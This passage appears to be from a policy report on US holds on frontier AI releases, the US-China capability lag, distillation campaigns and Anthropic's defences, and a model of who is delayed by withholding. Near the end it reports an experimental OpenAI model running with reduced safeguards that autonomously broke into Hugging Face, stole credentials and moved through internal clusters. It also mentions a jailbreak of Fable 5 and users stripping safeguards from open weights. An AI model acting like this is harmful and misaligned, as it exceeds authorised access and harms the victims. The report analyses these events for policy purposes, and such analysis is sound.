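CAISI also keeps the PortBench tasks secret, so no developer can train on them. *How far behind are open models?* compared nine public benchmarks with eight private ones and found that open models were four to six months behind on the public ones and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Developers may train on material that resembles the public questions, deliberately or not, and they choose which results to advertise. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for it, and Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). GLM-5.3 was half a year behind on Epoch's broader index. CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks before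 seeing DeepSeek's results, which is a good reason to give its estimate of an eight-month gap more weight than DeepSeek's estimate of two months.

Test conditions also affect the measured gap. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5% to 10% when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai supplies. AISI thinks it slightly underrated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to improve their performance. The largest distortion may come from how testers treat safeguards. CAISI switched off the companies' filters on the American models to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers get the models with the filters on. AISI's testers met few refusals from the open-weight models, and when V4 Pro refused a task, they asked again. The practical gap is therefore smaller than the measured one for someone with bad intentions and a normal account.

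High scores can also overstate what a model could do in a real attack. The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers deliberately built a way in. AISI and CAISI conclude from K3's one success that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks that it already had access to. But a model that trails the frontier by months can still be dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

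### What a hold does to the gap

Suppose that an American laboratory finishes a model at time t and would normally release it at once. Chinese developers reach the same level L months later through their own work. Now the government makes every American model wait H months. The public gets the American model at t + H and the Chinese one at t + L, as before. The gap between them is

(t + L) − (t + H) = L − H.

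The gap does not depend on the date t, so it is the same for every generation of models. If the lag is three months and the hold is one month, an American model finished on 1 January comes out on 1 February, and its Chinese equal comes out on 1 April, two months later. The next American model, finished on 1 May, comes out on 1 June, and its equal on 1 August, also two months later. The gap falls from three months to two when the policy begins and then stays at two.

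| Lag without a hold | Public gap with a 1-month hold | With a 4-month hold | With a 7-month hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 months | −1 month | −4 months |
| 6 months | 5 months | 2 months | −1 month |

A negative number means that the Chinese model comes out first. With a three-month lag and a four-month hold, the model finished on 1 January reaches the public on 1 May, a month after people could download an equally capable Chinese model. The American company then has to sell something that customers can already get elsewhere. Every release would be one month behind, but the gap would not grow. With a six-month lag, the same hold would leave the American company two months ahead. A government considering a four-month hold would need to know which estimate of the lag to believe.

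The waits so far have been much shorter. Even a six-week hold, consisting of a full 30-day review and then a partner stage like GPT-5.6's, would cut a three-month lead by only half and a six-month lead by a quarter.

The calculation assumes that Chinese developers progress independently. If they rely partly on distillation (training on the outputs of released American models), a hold slows them too, and the gap shrinks by less than H. A change in China's chip supply would alter L regardless of US release policy.

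### The prediction that the gap keeps closing

The arithmetic supports Mowshowitz's reply to Curran. A constant hold would have to last nine months to erase the nine-month lead that both assumed. If officials instead lengthened the hold by a month with each release, the lead would be gone after nine releases. The gap would also keep closing if L itself kept falling.

AISI's measurements suggest that L has been falling in hacking, but the fall began before the controls. AISI measured lags of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and four to seven months for V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, and GLM-5.2 came out within days of the June directive. Both had caught up with American models that were released without delay. In general ability, the lag has if anything widened slightly, since Epoch AI put the average at three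 months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

On 22 June, three days before news of the request to OpenAI, Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) fitted a straight line to open-weight models' shrinking lag on the Intelligence Index. The line reached zero on 3 December. Dborin did not believe this projection, because the average lag across 18 separate measures had stayed just under five months throughout. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while most of the others had grown moderately. On 3 December, Raschka found the best open-weight model 93 days behind.

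His figures show a narrower gap at release since the controls began, from 95 days for Kimi K3 in July to 64 for K3.1 Pro in November. That 31-day fall is about what a one-month hold would produce, but two models are too few to separate the effect of a hold from a good year at Moonshot. Before the controls, the gap varied by more than 31 days between strong releases, from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024 to 130 for R1 in January 2025.

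Nathan Lambert, who had earlier expected open models to fall further behind, wrote in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that the model had cut the gap from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five. He credited Moonshot's work on data, algorithms and scale, none of which depends on American release dates.

The best case that the gap will keep closing comes from Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which uses measurements of the longest tasks models can complete, based on how long a person would need. Mozilla found open models about 4.4 months behind. The length of task they could handle was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. Closed models could then handle tasks 1.74 times as long, a lead of 0.8 of a doubling. If both rates continued, open models would gain about 0.075 of a doubling a month and catch up in roughly 11 months, around the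 middle of 2027. That would happen with or without release controls, but a one-month hold would set the public closed models back by about 0.18 of a doubling and bring the date forward by about 2.4 months. Like Dborin's line, this is an extrapolation, and Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, says the gap "resets every release cycle".

### Public models and internal models

All these lags compare models after release, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A hold widens the gap between an American laboratory's best internal model and its best public one by H, as Curran expected, but does not change the gap between American and Chinese laboratories. In the example with a three-month lag and a one-month hold, customers see a two-month lead while the American laboratory is still three months ahead internally. The laboratory can keep using the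 finished model during the hold, unless an order also covers its staff, as the June directive did for Anthropic's foreign employees.

Outsiders can't measure the internal gap directly, because Chinese laboratories have unreleased models too. CAISI's July table offers partial evidence on the American side, since it includes Mythos Preview, which only selected partners could use. On ExploitBench, the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.2, scored 21%, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5, the best publicly released model in the table, and 57% for Mythos Preview.

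## How Chinese developers catch up, and whether withholding slows them

The formula L − H holds only if Chinese developers make progress independently of American releases. Anthropic and several US government agencies argue that Chinese developers learn much from American models once those are on sale. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part (domestic chips, talent and data) and a part that comes from the US through distillation, smuggled chips, returning researchers and other channels. They ask how large the gap would become if American companies slowed down, which can't be determined from the present gap.

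### What followers learn from

Chinese laboratories do their own research and read everyone else's published papers. A release gate affects neither, since papers come out whether or not a related model is on sale. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert judges from the laboratories' open research that they have excellent systems for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards successful attempts.

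Distillation depends on access to someone else's model. In the original sense, from a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues, it means training a "student" model to match the probabilities that a "teacher" model gives to each possible output. Hosted services don't show customers those probabilities, so nobody outside Anthropic can do this with Claude. People now use the term for a simpler method, in which a developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to write similar answers.

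Training on the teacher's written-out reasoning usually helps a student model more than training on its final answers alone. *The Distillation Game* (2026) describes an experiment in which a small open-weight Llama model at first solved under 1% of a set of school mathematics problems. It solved 3% after training on questions and answers alone, and 52% to 55% after training on the reasoning of commercial Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models. The starting score suggests that the untrained model could hardly lay out an answer, so some of the gain probably came from learning the format. The reasoning helped less on a harder set of problems, where the student solved 11% after training on answers alone and 12% to 16% with the reasoning added.

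Anthropic ran a similar test with Claude Opus 4.8 as the teacher, according to Xu Chao's summary, *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*. A student model trained on Claude's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, while one trained on only summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%. Hiding the full reasoning therefore makes distillation less effective, but a distiller can still learn much from the summaries.

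Lambert gives two reasons why copying another model's answers isn't enough to catch up. First, researchers have often seen training on a teacher model's outputs make the student model worse, for reasons that are hard to predict. Second, in reinforcement learning the student has to train on its own attempts rather than another model's, and generating them uses most of the compute.

### The allegations

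In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of running distillation campaigns against Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted over 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. Most of the traffic concerned coding, the use of software tools and multi-step reasoning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Delaying a release therefore delays when a developer like this can start learning from the model.

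Lambert, who builds open models, estimated how much training data the exchanges provided. If each exchange ran 10,000 to 25,000 tokens (word fragments), Moonshot and MiniMax would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. A comparable training set for Olmo 3, an open American model he worked on, held 20 billion, so the data was large enough to improve a model meaningfully. DeepSeek's share was too small to matter. Still, he doubted that distillation was crucial even in the later stages of these companies' training, and he thought its effect would be especially hard to express in months of lag.

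The US government went much further in September. A joint advisory by the NSA, the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI (2026) calls distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development work. The agencies added Alibaba, Z.ai and the start-up StepFun to the three companies Anthropic had named, and thought the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation. Some of their dates don't fit. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so it can't have contributed to the R1 that came out that January and alarmed investors. The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models.

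The agencies also wrote that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. Because of the June suspension, Fable 5 had been on sale for only about 18 days by then. That was long enough to gather data for the last stages of training, but most of K3's training almost certainly happened earlier. If the agencies are right, the suspension may have deprived Moonshot of some weeks of access to its best source of training data.

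### Is it theft?

In July, American officials had already accused Moonshot of stealing intellectual property. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that researchers saw no evidence for the charge and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations. A developer can invent a better design and still train its model on Claude's answers, so the innovations don't disprove the charge.

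China's Ministry of Commerce replied to the September advisory within days. According to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, the ministry's spokesperson called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique used by developers worldwide, including American companies. The spokesperson accused Washington of a double standard and promised countermeasures if it acted against Chinese companies on this pretext.

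Anthropic agrees with part of this. It calls distillation a legitimate method, which developers routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models, but objects to others distilling its models without permission. Someone who does this uses a service's answers in a way its terms forbid, but does not steal the model's weights. Lambert recalls that academics and small American developers worried about the same terms in 2022 and 2023, and that no company took action against them. The Chinese campaigns differ in their scale and their use of fraudulent accounts, but they also collected answers rather than weights.

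American developers also learn from Chinese models, and they can do so more thoroughly because they have the weights. They can see a model's full reasoning and its probabilities, which makes even distillation in the 2015 sense possible, and no host can cut off their access. Olmo 3's developers trained it partly on answers from Alibaba's Qwen models. Lambert thinks training on text from any model one doesn't own is arguably distillation, and gives his own team's work as an example. The leading American laboratories have less to gain from this, because their own models produce better training material. US release controls don't affect what American developers can learn from Chinese models, but Chinese limits on publishing weights would reduce it.

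### The October countermeasures

On 12 October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) announced that new methods had cut the data distillers harvest by around 90% to 99%. The figure refers to Claude's reasoning, of which distillers now got "10 to 100 times" less, in the words that Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes. Xu describes three layers of defence:

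- Anthropic restricts who can read and reuse the record of Claude's reasoning. The main restriction at first covered only new accounts, and Anthropic has since applied it to every account that reaches Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2 through its programming interface.
- A filter looks for attempts to extract the reasoning and blocks them. Its false-alarm rate is below 0.1%.
- Accounts that keep trying get tighter usage limits, and since 24 September they also pay for the requests that Anthropic blocks.

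Anthropic has also closed tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack starting. It says it gave up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. That volume is several times Lambert's estimate for the campaigns Anthropic reported in February, although the two figures may count different kinds of token.

The 90% to 99% figure probably overstates how much Anthropic has hindered Chinese developers. The company can count only the extraction it detects, and a student model can still learn something from final answers. Distillers can also use other companies' models, which is why Anthropic is urging its competitors to build similar defences.

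Fable 5 launched with a more selective defence. According to Anthropic's announcement, quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, Anthropic routes requests that look like distillation to the weaker Opus 4.8 and tells the user. This in effect withholds Fable 5 from suspected distillers while everyone else uses it. To the extent that this works, it slows imitators without making customers wait, so there is less reason to use a release gate to slow them.

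### Computing power

Distillation also helps developers work around a shortage of chips, and Chinese developers need that help more than most. Lambert describes distillation as a shortcut to more computing power, because the American company's machines produce the training text.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, examined one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units in satellite images, worked out how much power the buildings could use, and used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. They estimated that the site holds about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older type. A 910C does roughly three quarters of the work of an Nvidia H100, the chip usually used for comparison, so the site matches about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000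 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, and even the top of the interval would be only about 12%.

Huawei also makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less total computing power, calculated by multiplying the number of chips by the performance of each. Smuggling memory chips would not close the gap. According to Epoch AI, if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of advanced memory in 2028, its output would still be about 11% of Nvidia's.

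The gap between the two countries is smaller than the gap between the two chipmakers, presumably because Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage at nine to one, and Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution puts it at about seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. American companies also planned to spend far more. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned a total of $650 billion for a single year, according to Brookings, a Washington think tank.

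American export policy could change this quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. That would probably help Chinese developers far more than a few weeks' delay to an American model would.

### A hold when followers learn from releases

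Suppose that a Chinese developer needs D months to match an American model by learning from it after its release. Without that help, it would need I months, counted from the day the American model is ready. The American company finishes the model at time t and releases it at t + H. The Chinese equal arrives by the quicker route, at t + I or t + H + D, whichever is earlier. Subtracting the American release date gives the public gap:

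gap = the smaller of (I − H) and D.

With D at four months, the gap comes out as follows.

| Months needed without help (I) | Gap with no hold | 1-month hold | 4-month hold | 7-month hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 months | 3 months | 0 | −3 months |
| 6 | 4 months | 4 months | 2 months | −1 month |
| 12 | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months |

All three rows start from the same four-month lag, so measuring the lag more precisely would not show which row is right. If I is 4, the developer is effectively independent, and each month of hold shortens the American company's lead by a month. If I is 12, the company can hold a model for up to eight months without losing any of its lead.

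The safety gain differs even more. With I at 12, a four-month hold delays the equivalent Chinese model from month 4 to month 8, which also delays attackers who rely on open weights. With I at 4, that model arrives in month 4 with or without the hold. So the rule that a hold gains nothing once it outlasts the lag applies only to an independent follower.

The gap could even widen, because D would grow if an American developer spent the hold improving its defences against distillation. A hold also keeps rivals from using the model as a tool. The three agencies allege that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, in developing its own software.

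In practice, developers mix the two routes, so the effect of withholding is less clear-cut than any row of the table shows. A company that can't reach the newest American model can learn from the previous one, or from a competitor's model that the government hasn't held back. Holding back one company's model for a month might therefore slow Chinese developers by much less than a month.

Nobody has a good estimate of I. America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* suggests that without distillation the American lead might be "far larger than seven months". Anthropic's essay *2028* says the US might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if it dealt with both distillation and evasion of the chip controls. The institute campaigns for a harder line on China and Anthropic sells the models in question, so both have reasons to give high estimates. Anthropic's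 range also assumes fewer chips for China, so it doesn't estimate the effect of stopping distillation alone. Lambert's scepticism implies that I is not much larger than D.

### Evidence that would tell the two cases apart

The America First Policy Institute argues that the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by a steady few months since early 2025, and that a regular cycle from distillation to release explains this better than independent innovation. It adds that China lacks the chips to keep up otherwise. The chip shortage is the stronger part of the argument, because a steady lag would also appear if Chinese developers simply reused published methods a few months after everyone else. Following also takes fewer resources than leading, even without distilling another model, because the follower already knows what is possible.

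Differences between skills are more informative. Dborin found the lag shrinking in coding but not in most other skills, and coding was a main target of all three campaigns Anthropic described. This fits the dependent case. But a computer can check whether a program works, so coding also suits reinforcement learning, which a developer has to do for itself.

The holds so far have been too short to show whether withholding slows Chinese developers. A shift of 13 or 18 days can't be detected in lag estimates that are uncertain by a month or more. Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview seemed to offer a better test for hacking ability, because Chinese developers trying to match it had no equally strong public model whose outputs they could train on. That changed in July, when OpenAI put GPT-5.6, with its reportedly "Mythos-like" ability, on general sale. A future test would need every American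 model at the new level to stay private for several months.

Anthropic's new defences may provide the best evidence of how much distillation matters. Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up with Claude Fable 5.1 in 64 days, even though accounts opened after 31 August faced tighter limits on Claude's reasoning. This is only weak evidence against heavy dependence on Claude, because older accounts escaped the main restriction and other American models were still available. Chinese models trained mostly in 2027 will provide stronger evidence. If they fall behind in coding and tool use but not in other skills, distillation probably mattered a great deal. A large shipment of H200 chips in the same months could hide the effect.

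## Who is delayed when a model is withheld

When the US government withholds an American model because of its hacking ability, it delays only the people who have no other way to get that ability. A foreign intelligence service might steal the weights, buy access through an intermediary or run a comparable Chinese model. A small hospital's IT department probably can't do any of these quickly, so the hospital could wait longer than the intelligence service. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) analyzes this problem mathematically, comparing the benefits and harms to society of different ways of releasing a dangerous but useful AI model.

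### Policies, actors and substitutes

Commey compares four policies:

- Controlled access. The developer keeps the weights and offers hosted access, possibly only to approved users.
- A defender-first window. Selected defenders get the model at once, and the developer publishes the weights after a set time.
- Safeguarded open weights. The developer publishes the weights at once, with refusals trained into them.
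- Minimally restricted open weights. The developer publishes the weights at once with few safeguards.

Three kinds of actor use the model. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for substitutes and remove safeguards. Opportunistic adversaries have little skill or money, and their numbers grow as access gets easier. Distributed defenders are the many separate organisations and software maintainers that each protect their own systems.

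A rich gang with no technical skill fits neither of Commey's two classes of attacker well. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers often do not state which attackers they are worried about, and proposes describing each by technical skill, prior knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

A substitute for a withheld model only has to be good enough for a particular task. In June, for example, Kimi K2.7 could replace Fable 5 for finding the software vulnerabilities described in Amazon's report, but perhaps not for carrying out a full attack.

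Commey assumes that, while the developer withholds the model, each actor without a substitute has a chance of getting one that stays constant from month to month. The annual rate λ sets this chance, and the average wait is 1/λ years. Commey uses illustrative rates, not estimated from data, of 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of 1.05 and 1.43 years. When an actor has several independent routes to a substitute, their rates add up. For example, if both sides could get a foreign model at a rate of 0.70 and adversaries could also steal one at a rate of 0.25, the adversaries' total rate would be 0.95.

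### Who loses more access

The calculation counts early access for more than late access, using a discount rate ρ of 0.35 a year. An actor who gets a substitute at time T has it from then on, and that access is worth

∫ e^(−ρt) dt, from T to infinity, = e^(−ρT) / ρ.

T is random, and the average value of e^(−ρT) is λ / (λ + ρ). The expected discounted access is therefore

A = λ / [ρ(λ + ρ)].

This gives adversaries about 2.09 discounted years of access (0.95 / (0.35 × 1.30)) and defenders about 1.90 (0.70 / (0.35 × 1.05)). An actor with access from the first day would get 2.86 (1 / 0.35). Permanently withholding the model therefore deprives adversaries of about 0.77 discounted years of access and defenders of about 0.95.

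The fraction λ / (λ + ρ) rises with λ whatever the discount rate ρ. So when a model is withheld, adversaries have more access than defenders if and only if adversaries find substitutes faster. Withholding still delays adversaries, so this doesn't make release the better policy.

Commey also works out how much immediate release would add to each side's ability by a given date. The chance that an actor still has no substitute at time t is e^(−λt). If the model is worth q to that actor, release adds

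q × e^(−λt).

Commey's illustrative values for q are 1.10 for adversaries and 0.95 for defenders. With these values, release adds 1.02 for adversaries and 0.90 for defenders at 30 days, because hardly anyone has found a substitute yet and the side that can do more with the model gains more from its release. The order reverses at about seven months, and after a year release adds about 0.43 for adversaries and 0.47 for defenders. On these numbers, the argument that withholding hurts defenders most applies to holds of many months, but the American holds so far have lasted weeks.

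The assumption of independent waits fits Chinese open-weight models badly. When Moonshot publishes a model, attackers and defenders can download it on the same day. If downloading were the only way to get a model, the two rates would be equal and the adversaries' advantage would disappear. The advantage has to come from extra routes, such as theft, or from defenders who can't use what they can download. According to Commey, Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3. A small hospital can't afford that many, though a state agency can. Other companies can host such a model for smaller customers, but a hospital may not want to send them its security data.

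Commey's average waits are also longer than the four to seven months by which open-weight models trail in hacking. If both sides waited five months on average, each would lose only about 0.36 discounted years from withholding.

### The defender-first window

A defender-first window is a period in which selected defenders have a model before the public does. GPT-5.6's preview and the restricted release of Mythos Preview were both examples. Early access gives defenders a head start only if they find the flaws in their systems, write and test fixes, and get them installed before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release.

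Let μ be the rate at which defenders finish deploying protection and τ the length of the window. The chance that they finish around time t is proportional to μe^(−μt), and the chance that adversaries still have no substitute by then is e^(−λt), where λ is the adversaries' rate. Multiplying the two and adding up over the window gives

P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

Commey's baseline for μ is 2.5 a year, so deployment takes 4.8 months on average. With λ at 0.95, a 30-day window succeeds about 18% of the time. If deployment took one month on average (a rate of 12 a year), the window would succeed about 61% of the time.

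| Length of window | Deployment takes 4.8 months on average | Deployment takes 1 month on average |
|---|---|---|
| 13 days, as for GPT-5.6 | 8% | 34% |
| 30 days | 18% | 61% |
| 4 months | 50% | 91% |
| No limit | 72% | 93% |

Short windows fail mainly because defenders run out of time, not because adversaries find substitutes. Even if adversaries had no chance of finding one, a 30-day window would succeed only 19% or 63% of the time. The exception is when an adversary already has a substitute as the window opens, because defenders then get no head start.

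Only testers have the model during the government's 30-day review, so the review is not a defender-first window in this sense. Defenders' time starts when the review ends, unless officials pass on the flaws that testers find. On 14 July the White House announced a possible channel for this, a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle that checks software flaws found with AI and reports them to the people who can fix them. Commey notes that the announcement included no figures for how quickly anyone repairs the flaws.

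The formula also describes a single typical deployment. A major browser's developers can release a fix in days, while a water utility may need months to install one. Commey would therefore end a window when certain results are achieved, such as tested patches and protected systems, rather than on a set date. The formula omits the risk that attackers work backwards from a fix, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox's.

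More than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, warned in an open letter in August that defenders had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. They described a "limited window to strengthen cyber defenses", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Several signatories sell the models and services that defenders would buy, but the estimate is close to the measured lag in hacking.

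### When controlled access comes out ahead

Commey ranks the four policies by adding up the benefits of access, then subtracting the harm from attacks and a one-off penalty for publishing weights, since they can't be withdrawn afterwards. Harm rises more than proportionally with attackers' lead in ability over defenders. With the illustrative values, a defender-first window of 1.72 years scores best, at −1.067. Publishing safeguarded weights at once comes a close second at −1.112. Controlled access scores −1.459, and publishing the weights with few safeguards does worst, at −1.955.

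Commey capped the window at two years, and the best length, 1.72 years, came out close to that cap, so it should not be read as a recommendation. It is also about 20 times as long as a 30-day wait. The calculation assumes that the developer publishes the weights when the window ends, whereas OpenAI kept hosting GPT-5.6 after its general release, so in Commey's terms GPT-5.6 is still under controlled access. The ranking is therefore more useful for deciding whether to publish a model's weights than whether to delay a hosted model by a month. The window formula applies to both decisions, though adversaries gain less on release day if a hosted model's safeguards hold.

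Commey tested how much the ranking depends on the input values by repeating the calculation for 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, spread evenly over ranges chosen in advance. Commey then repeated the test with narrower and wider ranges.

| Policy | Share of combinations where it is best, main ranges | Same, wide ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% | about 24% |
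| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 6.8% | 10.6% |

With the narrow ranges, controlled access was best in 7.7% of combinations. Its share quadruples with the wide ranges, even though no new evidence was added. As Commey says, the percentages are not probabilities, and they can't show that open release is usually right. In 118 of the 642 combinations where the defender-first window was best, its margin was less than 0.01.

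The results are more useful for showing which inputs favour control. Misuse by unskilled attackers matters most. Controlled access was best in 2.5% of cases in the quarter of the main combinations with the least such misuse, and in 38.2% in the quarter with the most. How quickly sophisticated adversaries find substitutes matters less. Controlled access was best in 25.3% of cases in the slowest quarter and still in 12.9% in the fastest. It was also best less often as the assumed benefits of wider access grew, falling from 31.5% of cases to 6.5%.

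Skilled attackers have other options, while unskilled ones mostly don't. If unskilled attackers have no substitute, release gives them the model's full value whenever it happens. Commey proves, for a simplified version of the calculation, that the case for open release over control always gets stronger as skilled attackers find substitutes faster. In some cases, release is better once substitution is fast enough. But if misuse by unskilled attackers is severe enough, or the irreversible losses are large enough, control is better however fast skilled attackers find substitutes.

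Control also looks better when defenders find substitutes faster than adversaries do. In one of Commey's examples, the model is equally useful to both groups, but defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 a year and adversaries at 0.2. After a year, release has added about 3.7 times as much to the adversaries' ability as to the defenders'.

Much of this depends on how well safeguards work. Commey assumes that controlled access reduces misuse by unskilled attackers to 4% of what it would be with unrestricted weights, and that safeguards on published weights deter 62% of such misuse. The jailbreak of Fable 5 is a reason to doubt the 4% figure. The 62% figure may be too high, because one skilled person can remove a model's safeguards and share the result for unskilled users to download.

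Once an equally capable Chinese open-weight model is released, unskilled attackers also have a substitute, and it may be cheap. Commey cites estimates by Britain's AI Security Institute that one long run on its simulated networks costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. These estimates use advertised prices and leave out the attacker's labour and the work of gaining access to a target. So withholding a model keeps a capability from most unskilled attackers only for about as long as Chinese open-weight models take to match it.

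Developers of hosted models can also withhold a single ability. OpenAI said on 1 September that its Astra model had reached its "critical" threshold for hacking. It planned a broad release but would at first limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). If the restriction holds, unskilled attackers and defenders outside the group of testers have to wait, but ordinary customers don't.

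### Hugging Face and the blocked investigation

The experimental OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 used a malicious dataset to exploit two flaws in the software that processes uploaded data. It then collected passwords and access keys and moved through several internal clusters of machines over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the attacker as a system of autonomous AI agents that took many thousands of actions.

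Hugging Face wanted AI models to read a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what had happened. It first tried frontier models from commercial providers, but their filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and malicious code. Hugging Face said the filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". It then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours a job that would usually take days. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

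According to Commey, OpenAI's August investigation traced the break-in mainly to IM1, an internal research model that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI also admitted it could have reacted sooner to prevent the break-in.

Fortune (2026) noted that the use of a Chinese model got even more attention than the attack. Supporters of open weights can fairly point out that the safeguards on hosted models stopped the defenders, while the attacker worked without them. But the models that refused to help were already on sale, so the case is not evidence that release gates delay defenders. A gate on public release also would not have stopped IM1, because OpenAI had never released it.

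Hugging Face quickly found a substitute in GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released only the month before, and had the staff and machines to run it. A smaller company with the same problem might have had to do without a substitute. Nobody ran a matched comparison, so it is unclear how much time Hugging Face lost to the refusals or how much better an unfiltered American model would have done. A ban on American companies using Chinese models would have taken away Hugging Face's fallback without hindering the attacker.

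Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises companies to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an attack. Commey suggests an emergency mode, in which a provider lifts its filters for identified responders working on a particular incident and keeps a log that the responders can't alter. Providers could then keep strict filters for everyone else, but an attacker who stole a responder's account would also get the unfiltered model.

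### Weaknesses that take years to repair

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) says the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and are not an immediate threat to the public. The companies told the US government about the findings, restricted access to them and are not publishing their methods. Neither the companies nor the government has said which algorithms the weaknesses affect, or whether the findings break or only weaken them, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026).

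The remedy is to move to post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer algorithms designed to withstand future quantum computers. These use different mathematics, and the companies say the weaknesses do not affect the official US versions. Anthropic had separately published papers that weaken the mathematical case for two of the newer algorithms but do not give a practical attack. Governments and companies had planned the move for years and have been bringing it forward.

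| Who is moving | Target date |
|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI, for their own systems | First half of 2027 |
| Google | 2029 |
| US federal agencies | 2030 for exchanging keys, 2031 for digital signatures |
| All users of US federal standards | Old algorithms disallowed after 2035 |

Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) gives Google's date and reports that an executive order had moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030. EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) gives the separate date for signatures and the final cut-off. That article covers the official transition plan, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* by Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2026). Some equipment will take longer than any of these dates suggest. The NSA (2026) warned on 2 December that the cryptography built into some devices is difficult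 or impossible to update, so owners may have to replace the hardware. Hurst's *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (2026) notes that the operators of military and intelligence systems may have to keep their equipment running for decades.

Neither company has estimated how soon someone else could make the same discovery, so comparing these dates with the capability lag is an inference. The lag of two to seven months is measured against released American models. The models that found the weaknesses were unreleased, so their lead is longer, perhaps a year in all. If that guess is right, Anthropic and OpenAI would finish their own repairs in time, but Google and the federal agencies would not.

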